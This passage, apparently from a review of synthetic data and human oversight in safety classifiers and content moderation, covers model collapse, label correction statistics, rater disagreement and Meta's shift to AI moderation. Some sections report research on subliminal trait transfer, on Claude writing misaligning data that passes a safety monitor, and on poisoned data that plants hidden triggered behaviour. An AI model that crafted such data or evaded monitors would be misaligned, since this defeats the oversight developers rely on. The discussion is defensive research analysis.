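No published study appears to have measured collapse over several generations of safety classifiers. *Exploring responsible applications of Synthetic Data to advance Online Safety Research* (2024) raised the concern and said the consequences of training increasingly on synthetic data were not yet fully understood.

The closest experiments studied other systems or a different kind of failure. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, tracked bias in ordinary image classifiers as they added generated pictures over successive generations. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a safety classifier trained against a generator designed to fool it. The generator sometimes degraded until it produced little more than strings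 of "and" and "the." This failure occurred in the generator, within one training process, and a developer would spot it immediately.

The theory applies only partly to classifiers. A classifier doesn't write anything, so its mistakes can spread only if developers use its decisions to label or select data for a later model. Most of the methods in earlier sections also run once, from written rules or real seeds to a finished classifier. *ToxiCraft* comes closer to a loop because it returns its best generated posts to the pool of seeds.

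A loop is more likely to form when an old classifier labels the training data for a new one. The new classifier then inherits the old one's blind spots, just as a preference model inherits those of its judge model. The human-labeled examples that could correct these blind spots may be a tiny part of the training set by then. Developers can avoid the loop by generating each new training set from the rules and keeping the original human labels. Collapse is therefore a much smaller danger for classifiers than the distribution gap within a single round.

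### Traits hidden in number sequences

A model can learn something unintended even from data that keeps all its variety. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that has no visible connection to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical case. A "teacher" model told to love cats writes lists of numbers. Researchers remove everything except the numbers and train a "student" model on them, and the student sometimes starts naming the cat as its favorite animal.

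A content filter that looks for mentions of cats could not catch this. The effect isn't limited to animals. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) cites later work in which abilities and a tendency to hack passed from teacher to student in the same way.

Subliminal learning has limits, however. Cloud and colleagues found that it requires the teacher and student to start from the same model. Nief and colleagues also found the effect fragile. In one setting, a student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the same background instructions as the training, but in only 13% when the researchers removed those instructions. The rate before training was 9%.

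Nief and colleagues saw the effect when they trained the student with LoRA, but not when they trained all of its weights. LoRA uses fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added weights. Clarke and colleagues transferred a trait with full training in a somewhat different experiment, but in most of those runs the trait later faded to zero. The effect also occurs in OpenAI's models, but the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't check whether LoRA explains those results.

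Subliminal learning is a remote risk for most of the classifiers in earlier sections. Their developers usually trained one kind of model on another's text, such as BERT on messages from Llama. Also, the students in the subliminal learning experiments learned to reproduce the teacher's output, while an ordinary classifier learns only to predict a label. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers are a partial exception because their training included some text prediction.

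The risk is greater for chatbots. In Constitutional AI, the helpful-only model that wrote the training answers was closely related to the chatbot, so any hidden trait could plausibly have passed from one to the other. There is no evidence that this happened.

### Data that passes inspection

Developers also screen training data for harmful content. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested how well such screening withstands deliberate evasion. They instructed Claude to write data that would misalign a small research model (make it behave in ways its developers did not want) while passing a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude succeeded when given enough attempts.

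The researchers deliberately made the contest one-sided by letting Claude practice against the monitor, and Anthropic also relies on other defenses. The target was also a model's general behavior. It is unknown whether similar data could corrupt a classifier, which only has to give a score. An ordinary generator has no harmful goal, but it gets some of the same practice when a pipeline keeps rewriting examples until a filter accepts them.

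Clarke and colleagues found that inspecting or testing one batch of data at a time can also mislead a developer. In their experiments, "poisoned" data had little effect alone but gave a model a hidden behavior once the researchers added similar, clean data. In one case, a language model trained on examples of cheating on tasks gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, close to the 4.3% rate before that training. After the researchers mixed in clean examples, the rate rose to 15.7% under instructions like those attached to the poisoned examples but stayed near the original level under ordinary instructions.

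This complicates the usual remedy for model collapse, mixing synthetic data with real data. Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean examples help the model learn what distinguishes the poisoned ones. When all the examples are poisoned, the model can't learn whether the behavior is tied to the task or to an incidental feature, such as the wording of the instructions. Clean examples of the same task show that it is tied to the feature.

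One of their experiments resembles training a safety classifier because it used labeled examples. They trained a small classifier on handwritten digits, some of which had both a small mark and a wrong label. The table shows how often the mark caused the same error on other digits, which were always labeled correctly in training.

| Training data | Marked digits misread |
| --- | --- |
| Poisoned set alone | 9.8% |
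| With clean examples of the mislabeled digits | 60.5% |
| With more clean examples of the other digits | 6.2% |

The classifier that misread 60.5% of marked digits made the same error on at most 0.3% of those digits without the mark, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem. The mark almost always caused the error on the kinds of digit that the researchers had mislabeled, whether the classifier trained on the poisoned set alone or with clean data added. A developer who knew about the mark could therefore have found the problem before mixing the two sets, but could not have known how far it would spread.

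Something similar could happen in safety data without an attacker. Suppose one generator writes in a distinctive format, and the pipeline wrongly labels its veiled threats as harmless. When a developer adds correctly labeled threats from other sources, the classifier may learn to treat that format as a sign that text is harmless. Most users wouldn't write in that format, which limits the damage, but anyone who noticed the pattern could exploit it.

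Nobody has shown this in a text classifier. Apart from the digit classifier, Clarke and colleagues used two small language models, mostly trained with LoRA, using poisoned data constructed for the experiments. They suggest removing or standardizing features that reveal an example's source before mixing data from different sources, but have not tested this.

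## How much human-labeled data is still needed

Real examples usually improve a classifier trained on synthetic ones, but someone has to label them, and reading them may be harmful. The minimum number needed depends on whether they are used to train the classifier or to test it. In fact-checking and question answering, training on a few hundred human examples gave much of the benefit of training on thousands, though nobody has shown this for safety data. Testing a finished classifier can require people to read more examples, but most of those can be harmless.

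### Replacing the last tenth

In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) used four datasets for checking claims against a text and four for answering questions about a text. They had GPT-3.5 write synthetic examples from the same texts. They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mixtures of human and synthetic examples, keeping the total number of examples fixed, and tested it on human examples.

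On almost all the datasets, replacing up to 90% of the human examples lowered performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10% lowered it much more. Models trained on 5,000 examples reliably performed better when 125 of them (2.5%) were human examples than when none were.

Ashok and May also added 200 human examples to purely synthetic sets and estimated how many extra synthetic examples would have helped as much. For four of the datasets, the median estimates were 237, 6,006, 16,905 and 36,901. The estimates come from a fitted curve on which the score rises with the logarithm of the number of examples, so small differences in score become large differences in quantity. If doubling the synthetic data adds one point, matching a three-point gain takes eight times as much data, and a six-point gain takes 64 times as much. Ashok and May advise against taking the numbers literally. They suspect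 that human data has some value that no amount of synthetic data can supply, but they couldn't establish what it is, and the synthetic examples were about as varied as the human ones.

None of these are safety tasks, and they probably suited synthetic data. GPT-3.5 wrote about real documents and had human examples in its prompt, so even the fully synthetic sets drew on real material. Judging whether a document supports a claim is also less subjective than judging whether a message is harassment. Ashok and May cite earlier work in which synthetic data helped less on subjective tasks, so a safety classifier may need a larger share of human-labeled data.

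### Mixtures in safety classifiers

Nobody appears to have published the same experiment on safety data. ToxiGAN kept half of the real posts, and the cyberbullying study kept none of the real messages when it trained on synthetic ones, so their results don't show what happens between those two amounts.

The closest test covers only small synthetic shares, up to 15%. Pulipaka (2026), in *PSK@EEUCA 2026*, trained a classifier to sort chat messages from the game World of Tanks into six categories, from harmless to extremist. A language model paraphrased real messages from the rarer categories, because messages it wrote from scratch were too generic. Pulipaka added these paraphrases to about 36,500 real training messages. Macro F1 on the test set was 0.597 with no synthetic text, 0.623 with 5% and 0.585 with 10%, and it fell as low as 0.465 at other shares.

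Pulipaka concludes that 5% is the best share, but the scores show no steady trend, and the test set had only three extremist messages. The 5% classifier caught all three and raised one false alarm. Missing one would have lowered macro F1 by about 0.03, more than the whole gain from adding synthetic text. Synthetic data may also make results less stable, since *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* found that scores varied more with synthetic examples than with human ones.

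Results for images don't point to an ideal ratio either. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) tested classifiers of trauma images with one, two, five and ten synthetic images for every real one. Raising the synthetic share did not reliably help.

*Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) describes a Polish safety classifier, trained partly on synthetic data, that detects hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Of its 26,248 training texts, only 1,294 (4.9%) are synthetic, but the share is about 41% for self-harm. When the researchers asked GPT-5 for self-harm examples, a content filter blocked about 90% of the requests, so they used templates to combine verbs, targets and contexts.

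The small share of synthetic data seems to have mattered a great deal. Removing it lowered macro F1 by 16 points, from 0.633 to 0.472, on Gadzi Język, a set of 520 mostly criminal requests to a chatbot. But the researchers had written the synthetic prompts to imitate that style of request, which was scarce in the rest of their data. They also chose the classifier's thresholds using the test set. Only four of the 520 prompts were vulgar, but vulgarity counts for a fifth of macro F1, so missing all four would explain half of the drop.

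The next table compares Baszta with Sójka, a classifier of similar size trained on 6,885 texts that volunteers labeled. The researchers tuned both systems on the same data. False positive rates are in parentheses.

| Test | Baszta, F1 | Sójka, F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gadzi Język (macro F1) | 0.712 | 0.782 |
| Cyberbullying | 0.671 (10%) | 0.438 (9%) |
| Posts removed by moderators | 0.667 (86%) | 0.754 (23%) |
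| Harmful prompts, machine-translated | 0.562 (36%) | 0.475 (20%) |
| Hate speech and harmless lookalikes | 0.644 (33%) | 0.767 (66%) |

Neither system is clearly better. The difference between them on Gadzi Język is well within the margin of error. Górski and colleagues labeled no data themselves, but they still relied on human labels because they reused public datasets, including the one that Sójka's volunteers had labeled.

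Choosing carefully which examples people label can also reduce the number needed. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025), a summary of work at Google, describes replacing about 100,000 crowdworker labels with 250 to 450 expert labels. The experts concentrated on cases near the boundary between categories, where the model struggled. The resulting model's agreement with experts was 55% to 65% higher than before.

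### Correcting AI labels with a small human sample

A small human sample can also correct the average of a much larger set of AI labels. Statisticians call one version of this method prediction-powered inference:

corrected rate = average AI label on all items + average (human label − AI label) on the sample

Suppose a judge model flags 12% of 100,000 messages as harmful. People check a random 500 of the 100,000 and find 50 harmful (10%), while the judge had flagged 62 of the same 500 (12.4%). The judge's rate on this sample is 2.4 points too high, so the corrected rate for the full set is 12 − 2.4 = 9.6%. This is slightly lower than the 10% that people found because the sample contained a slightly higher share of flagged messages than the full set.

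The correction works even if the judge is badly biased. As *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains, the judge's average on the sample and its average on the full set estimate the same quantity, so its bias cancels out. The sample has to be random, because if people check only the messages that look suspicious, the difference they measure doesn't apply to the rest.

How much the judge helps depends on how often it disagrees with people. Suppose it wrongly flagged 17 messages in the sample and missed 5. The 95% margin of error is then about 1.8 points, compared with 2.6 points for the human labels alone. People would have to check about 1,000 messages to be as precise without the judge, so using it roughly halves the number they have to read. If it disagreed with people on more than about 45 of the 500, using it this way would make the estimate less precise than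 the human labels alone.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version that avoids this problem by multiplying every AI label by a number λ. Setting λ to 1 gives the formula above, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. A suitable λ makes the estimate at least as precise as human labels alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas that a developer can use to work out in advance how many labels to collect. According to the same paper, people who treat AI labels as gold labels choose samples that are too small.

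The method corrects the overall rate but not the individual labels. A developer learns that about 9,600 rather than 12,000 of the messages are harmful, but still doesn't know which ones the judge got wrong.

### Correcting an AI judge's preferences

Training needs more than a corrected average, because a chatbot learns from each comparison. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same idea to the training loss. One of their methods builds on direct preference optimization, which trains a chatbot on pairs of answers without a separate preference model. The corrected loss is

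average loss with AI labels on the AI-labeled pairs − average (loss with AI label − loss with human label) on the human-labeled pairs

Suppose a judge model prefers abuse phrased as polite concern. The first term then rewards the chatbot for writing such abuse. If the human-labeled pairs include answers like this, the second term measures how much of the reward comes from the judge's mistake and subtracts that amount. Each human-labeled pair also gets a weight, because its answers may come from a different model and be of a kind the chatbot seldom writes.

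Xia and colleagues tested this on writing summaries, using a judge they deliberately biased toward long ones. The judge's labels matched the target labels 63% of the time. The table shows how often two evaluator models chose the chatbot's summary over a reference summary.

| Share of target labels | Mixed labels, Claude Haiku | Corrected, Claude Haiku | Mixed labels, GPT | Corrected, GPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
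| 5% | 67.1% | 69.5% | 69.5% | 69.9% |
| 10% | 67.9% | 73.4% | 70.3% | 72.5% |
| 20% | 71.8% | 74.6% | 71.9% | 74.1% |
| 30% | 72.5% | 76.3% | 72.9% | 74.8% |

With 10% target labels, the corrected method did about as well as simple mixing did with 30%. If that carried over to safety training, people could compare a third as many harmful answers for about the same result. The corrected method still did worse than training on target labels alone, which scored 81.6% with Claude Haiku and 77.2% with GPT.

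However, Claude Haiku supplied the target labels in this experiment in place of people. The researchers therefore corrected one model's bias to match another model's preferences, which may be more consistent than those of human raters. On conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, also labeled by Haiku, the score rose from 57.0% to 59.7%, with a margin of error of 1.9 points on each.

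The correction can't fix a bias that never appears in the human-labeled pairs, and a small random sample will often contain no examples of a rare kind of abuse.

### Why tests need real content

Classifiers often score higher on synthetic validation data than on real content, and having people verify every synthetic label does not solve this problem. For *ToxSyn-PT* (2025), a collection of generated Portuguese text about minorities, three annotators checked 5,208 examples, nearly all synthetic, and changed about 6% of the toxicity labels. This shows that the labels were mostly right, but not that the texts resemble what people post. The check also required the annotators to read thousands of texts, many of them hateful.

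Zhang and colleagues, who developed PersonaHate, say that its synthetic data is for training and does not replace human-written tests, which capture the norms and context of particular platforms.

A test also needs ordinary harmless content. Gadzi Język has almost none, and 97% of its prompts concern crime. When Górski and colleagues chose thresholds for the Baszta classifier to maximize its score on Gadzi Język, it flagged every safe text as criminal. With thresholds chosen on a more balanced set, it flagged 5.5% of safe texts, but its macro F1 on Gadzi Język fell to 0.496.

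The share of harmful prompts in a test also matters, because it can change which classifier looks better. On a translated test in which 44% of the prompts were harmful, the classifier HerBERT-PL-Guard had an F1 of 0.816 and Sójka had 0.475. But on real user traffic, where Górski and colleagues estimate that only a few percent of messages were harmful, Sójka's developers found that 78% of its flags were correct, compared with 32% of HerBERT-PL-Guard's. They judged each classifier by its own categories and didn't measure how much harmful content either one missed, so their comparison doesn't show which is better.

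### How developers check in practice

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) shows how often a safety classifier can raise false alarms. To find harmful documents in the text they would use to train a language model, the researchers had a classifier score each document from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe). They then had Claude Opus 4.6 rate 975 of the documents that had scored 5. Claude confirmed 2.7% as severe, about 26 documents, and rated 61% benign. Typical false alarms included spam, source code, chemical safety sheets and website ownership records.

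These mistakes did little damage because the researchers used the scores to choose which documents got a comment on the values involved. They had deliberately set the threshold low. A developer who deleted every flagged document would have lost a lot of harmless text.

No person rated the 975 documents, so "confirmed" means only that a second model agreed. People could have checked Claude's ratings on a random 100 of them, which would have exposed them to about three severe documents at that rate. The audit covered only documents that had scored 3 or higher, so it doesn't measure how many harmful ones the classifier missed.

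Many developers check less systematically than this. For *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025), Kapania, Ballard and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build generative AI systems and 10 experts on responsible AI, all in the United States. Participants most often validated synthetic data by looking through some of it, which they called "spot-checking" or "eyeballing." One described scrolling through a dataset to see whether it made sense. A few had run small studies with experts such as doctors. One team relied on the generator's own confidence in its output, while acknowledging that this was circular.

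Spot-checking can catch errors that affect every response. One participant asked a model for prompts reflecting various stereotypes and found that all the responses were about tacos, because a single example in the instructions mentioned Mexican food. But an error that affects one response in 500 is easy to miss in an informal look at a few dozen, which also gives no estimate of how common the error is.

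Participants described validation as a bottleneck and said their companies gave it lower priority than producing more data. "People just don't want to do [the validation] right now," one said, citing urgent deadlines. The interviews took place in mid-2024, and practice may have improved since. But generating text has also become cheaper, so people may have more of it to check.

### What an audit exposes people to

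A random sample allows reviewers to say something definite about what a classifier misses. If a share *p* of the messages it passes are harmful, the chance of finding none in a random sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If reviewers read 3,000 passed messages and find nothing harmful, they can be 95% confident that at most about 0.1% of passed messages are harmful. If they find one harmful message, the limit rises to about 0.16%. Both figures assume that reviewers recognize everything harmful they read. If they overlook a fifth of it, the first limit rises from 0.1% to 0.125%.

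Almost everything they read is harmless. Take the earlier example of a classifier that catches 80 of the 100 harmful messages among 100,000, with a false positive rate of 2%:

| | Passed messages | Flagged messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 97,922 | 2,078 |
| Harmful | 20 | 80 |
| Harmful messages in a random 3,000, on average | 0.6 | 115 |

(The last figure assumes that reviewers draw the flagged messages from a longer period with the same proportions.) Reading flagged messages therefore exposes a reviewer to nearly 200 times as much harmful content as reading the same number of passed messages.

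Reviewers can measure precision to within about two percentage points using a random sample of 400 flagged messages rather than 3,000. That sample would contain about 15 harmful messages. Reviewers see more harmful messages in a sample of the same size as the classifier improves, because a larger share of what it flags is harmful. At 82% precision, 400 flagged messages would include about 330 harmful ones.

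The passed messages are safer to read but less informative. A limit of 0.1% on 97,922 messages still allows 98 harmful ones. If the classifier had missed that many and caught 80, its recall would be 45%. An audit that finds no harmful messages therefore can't distinguish this classifier, whose recall is 80%, from one that misses more than half of them.

A larger audit would narrow the range. In 30,000 passed messages, reviewers would find about six harmful ones. If they already knew that the classifier had caught 80 harmful messages, they could put its recall above roughly 67%. At 20 seconds per message, reading all 30,000 would take about 167 hours, compared with 17 hours for 3,000. The work would be mainly slow and tedious, with little distress for reviewers.

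Rare categories are harder still. If a classifier missed every hateful threat, and these made up 0.017% of prompts, as in OpenAI's sample, reviewers who read 3,000 prompts it had passed would find no hateful threats about 60% of the time.

To measure recall on a rare category, developers have to collect harmful examples deliberately. With 400 examples, they can measure a recall of 80% to within about four percentage points, but reviewers have to read all 400, which means 1,200 readings if three people label each one. This exposure is probably the hardest to avoid, because neither synthetic examples nor a random sample of passed messages can replace real harmful content here.

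Developers can reuse such a test set for each new version of the classifier, as long as it stays out of the training data and still resembles current abuse. Górski and colleagues found that 899 of the 900 texts in PL-Guard, a carefully labeled public Polish test, had ended up in the training data of their classifier, Baszta. They therefore had to discard its near-perfect F1 of 0.997 for detecting unsafe texts in that test.

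## Which judgments still need people

An audit compares a classifier's decisions with people's, which assumes that people know the right answer. When they do, current models can often apply a written rule to ordinary posts fairly well. People still need to make the judgment when nobody has settled the rule, when the meaning depends on knowledge outside the text, when the harm is new, when informed people disagree, or when someone has to be accountable for the result.

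### How well models apply a written rule

Tests of older models revealed many of the known weaknesses of AI moderation. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) provides a more current comparison. The researchers collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and labeled each by hand. They gave general-purpose models Bluesky's policy and compared the models' decisions with those of Bluesky's moderation service, which combines automated labels with human moderators. The table shows the results on 1,000 random posts.

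| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 44% | 62% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's service | 100% | 12% | 0.22 |

Only about 27 of these posts broke the rules, so each one counts for nearly four percentage points of recall. Even so, the models clearly found more of them than Bluesky's service did. They also raised more false alarms, and 45% of the posts that Gemini 3.5 flagged were harmless.

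The comparison doesn't show that models judge posts better than people. The researchers' own labels served as the correct answers, so a model could at best match them. Bluesky may also have missed many posts because no moderator looked at them. A model's main advantage here is probably that it can read everything. The researchers reviewed 1,000 posts that Bluesky had left alone but that resembled ones it had moderated. They judged 35% of these harmful, and the models found 84% to 88% of the harmful ones.

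Llama Guard, a specialized guard model, had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built on. Giving it the full policy didn't close the gap. Training on one set of categories may have made it worse at applying another company's rules.

### Deciding what the rule is

Bluesky's policy is about 3,000 words long, and Meta's is about 26,000. Detail helps models apply the rules. When Majumdar and colleagues added each rule's scope and exceptions to the instructions, the models flagged roughly half as many posts, and F1 rose by up to 25%.

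Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 disagreed about rudeness even when they had the same complete policy. Gemma often labeled a post rude and cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen called it safe and cited an exception. A model's stated reason may not be its real one, but both passages are in the instructions. A stronger model can't settle which passage should take priority if the policy doesn't specify it. Bluesky has to decide, because the answer depends on what kind of conversation it wants on its platform.

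*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that better models may overcome today's biases and weakness in languages other than English, but that rules in a prompt still won't fully control what a model does. To help find the gaps, a developer can run two models on the same posts and ask people to rule on the kinds of case where the models disagree.

### Reclaimed words and local knowledge

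People sometimes use a slur for their own group with pride or affection, which linguists call reclaiming the word. The hate speech policy for ShieldGemma, a safety classifier from Google, prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group. A reclaimed racial slur arguably falls under both rules.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general-purpose models and four moderation systems on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. For each post, at least five members of the relevant community had judged whether the slur was used in a reclaimed or derogatory way. No system reliably agreed with them, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Adding definitions of both uses to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

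These results don't show that current frontier models fail in the same way. Apart from OpenAI's systems, which included GPT-4o, the models had about 7 to 9 billion parameters. The scoring also suited some systems poorly. WildGuard, for example, reports only whether a request is harmful, and the researchers counted a "harmful" result as a judgment that the slur was derogatory.

The annotators judged each post assuming that its author belonged to the group. On a live platform, even a better model often can't know whether that is true, and neither can a moderator from outside the community. Members of the community are best able to judge from context, but they then also have to read the derogatory posts aimed at them.

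Local politics raises similar problems. Meta left up a deepfake video of a local politician in the UK. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found that the video contained hate speech against refugees and should come down. Few reviewers elsewhere would recognize the politician. A reviewer who knows the politician and the local dispute is more likely to notice that the views are invented and to understand whom they target.

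### Harms that no rule covers yet

Early in 2026, AI-made videos falsely showed Iranian missiles flattening Tel Aviv and skyscrapers collapsing in the United Arab Emirates. Such videos reached hundreds of millions of viewers, according to the Oversight Board's *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*. A classifier trained on real war footage could correctly identify a missile strike and allow the video as news. The video is harmful because the event is false, which the classifier was not trained to detect.

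On March 10, the Oversight Board asked Meta to do more to help users identify deceptive AI content during conflicts, including by improving its labels. Someone had to recognize such videos as a separate problem before anyone could write a rule about them. A model could group similar user complaints and flag them for a reviewer.

User reports help only if someone acts on them. Harrison Dupré (2026) writes in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that Meta failed to remove AI-generated videos of physical child abuse even after users reported them. The article doesn't establish whether a person or a model reviewed those reports.

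### When raters disagree

People can also disagree about familiar cases. *DICES Dataset* (2023) collected more than 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations to compare raters from different backgrounds. In one part, 123 people rated each of 350 conversations.

The usual way to turn such ratings into a gold label is a majority vote. If 70 of the 123 raters call an answer safe and 53 call it unsafe, the label is "safe," and a model trained on it learns nothing about the 43% who objected. But some of the 53 may have misread the task. The DICES paper said more work was needed to separate sincere disagreement from error.

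Oesterling, Ren and colleagues at Apple tried to separate them without asking raters to explain themselves (*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, 2026). They listed features a conversation might have, such as a false claim by the user or an answer that changes the subject, and had a model mark which ones were present. For each rater, they fitted a short set of rules of the form "unsafe if this feature and that feature occur together." They compared each rater's rules with rules fitted to safety experts' labels, and also compared groups of raters with each other.

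| Cause of disagreement | Example from DICES | What a developer can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistake | Raters called a safe answer unsafe because the user's message was harmful | Clarify the task and check the work |
| Unclear rule | Raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user | Decide whether changing the subject is enough |
| Different values | Raters with a college education called a suggestion of tea for a cough unsafe, while those with a high school education or less called it safe | Decide how to weigh the two views |

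To test the method, the researchers told one AI rater to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted rules showed the difference. On ordinary AI raters, the rules predicted 71% to 83% of the labels. They are accurate enough to suggest where to look for differences between raters, but they are simplified guesses at a rater's reasons, and single conversations only illustrate the differences between groups.

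Oesterling and colleagues also acknowledge that unclear rules and different values overlap as causes of disagreement among raters. A developer who decides that changing the subject is enough clarifies the rule but also sides with some raters against others.

Developers who replace the raters with models still have to choose how disputed cases are judged. When five models labeled answers about drugs and weapons, each pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of them. A developer who picks one as the judge model therefore also adopts its labels for the disputed cases, perhaps without knowing what they are.

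Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's, so that a classifier flags whatever any of these groups considers unsafe. But this can only make a classifier stricter. With reclaimed slurs, the affected community may want fewer posts removed, and the method can't represent that preference.

### When experts disagree

Developers often turn to experts for the hardest cases. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. After practicing together for 90 minutes, they scored each answer on eight five-point scales, including empathy and correctness.

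The raters agreed poorly on every scale. Their intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Researchers usually consider anything below 0.40 poor. The correlation for all the ratings together was 0.269, so about 73% of the variation came from disagreement and measurement error.

The lowest agreement figure was for boundaries, meaning how clearly the chatbot conveyed its limits. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was −0.203 on this scale, where 0 is the level expected by chance. One psychiatrist averaged 3.8 out of 5, while another gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one accepted an answer that suggested professional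 help and didn't claim to be therapy.

This may be one of the easier disagreements to deal with, although Jafari and colleagues call it an irreducible conflict of values. A company can decide whether its chatbot must give the reminder, and all three psychiatrists could then check for it, though they might still disagree about whether the rule is wise.

Other differences would be harder to write into a rule. One psychiatrist asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold answer would make a person close the chat and never try again. The third stressed that an answer suited to one culture may be wrong for another.

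More raters would make the average steadier. If one rater's reliability is *r*, the reliability of an average over *k* similar raters is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.269, ratings from nine psychiatrists would need to be averaged to reach a reliability of 0.75, which counts as excellent. On the boundaries scale, the number would be 32. But if half of the psychiatrists require a reminder and half don't, their average score is about 3, which represents neither standard.

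The exact figures may not apply elsewhere, because the researchers chose three psychiatrists with different specialties and outlooks, and reliability scores also come out low when most answers are of similar quality. According to the abstract, the psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm, but the paper's table shows slightly more disagreement about answers on hallucinations. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether a high score on its harm scales means more harm or less.

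Still, the study is a strong argument against treating one expert's labels as the truth, because a judge model that perfectly imitated one of these psychiatrists would look unreliable to another.

### Decisions someone has to answer for

Some decisions need a person even if a model would usually get them right. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the case of Athenia Rodney, who had run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years. Hackers took over her accounts, and Meta then deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta employees, but nothing worked until the New York Times intervened.

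Even a perfect image classifier could not have settled this case, because an image doesn't show who controlled the account. Someone had to be able to consider other evidence, reverse the decision and explain it. A mistaken report to the police is even more serious, because an investigation may start before anyone corrects the mistake.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) assigns both decisions to people, who are to make the final ruling on appeals over disabled accounts and inform the police when the law requires it. But Constantin also describes a couple whose English-teaching business had nearly a million followers and who lost their appeal through what the article calls an automated process. "You cannot request another review of this decision," the reply read. Meta responded that its older tools had banned all five accounts in the Times's report. That response doesn't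 explain who or what rejected the appeals.

### Meta's switch to AI moderation

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would use more AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. Models would take on work such as repetitive reviews of graphic content, and people would keep the most complex decisions. Heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* cites Financial Times reporting that language models have already replaced about half of human review requests, and that Meta plans for them to handle nine out of ten for some types of content by the end of the year.

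Meta presents this as an improvement in quality. In its early tests, the newer systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. It says they work in languages spoken by 98% of people online and can adapt to regional slang and code words. Harrison Dupré quotes a Meta statement that "on average these systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans" and find 10% more violations.

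Meta employees gave the Guardian a different account in November. They said the systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts they shouldn't. They also said users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected, and one called the change "a mess." *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a Guardian passage reporting that Meta had cut some review teams by half or two-thirds. Slow corrections may therefore come from the lack of staff as much as from the models.

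Both accounts could be accurate. Suppose people make 100 mistakes per 1,000 decisions in every language, and the AI does better in widely used languages but worse in the rest:

| Posts | Share of decisions | Mistakes per 1,000, people | Mistakes per 1,000, AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Widely used languages | 90% | 100 | 80 |
| Other languages | 10% | 100 | 150 |
| Average | | 100 | 87 |

To use invented numbers, the AI could make 13% fewer mistakes overall while people who post in less common languages face 50% more. Readers can't check for this in Meta's announcements, which give no sample size, no error rates by language, and no breakdown of mistakes into wrongful removals and missed violations.

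It is also unclear who counts as "humans" in the 13% figure. Meta says it compares its systems' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. If those reviewers supplied the correct answers, the figure means the AI agrees with them more often than ordinary reviewers do. That would be useful, but Meta would need to keep experienced reviewers for every new test.

It is also unclear which model the figure describes. Meta attributed it to its "latest tests" in November but had already given the same numbers by June, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Around then, Meta was telling staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. The Bluesky results make an average improvement plausible for a model like Gemini, but they don't include Muse Spark.

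Meta's regular reports may eventually help. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) introduced data on enforcement precision, which should show how often Meta's removals are correct. However, the enforcement data in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) covers only the second half of 2025, before the March announcement. Small changes in precision matter because one percentage point is 10 million posts for every billion Meta removes.

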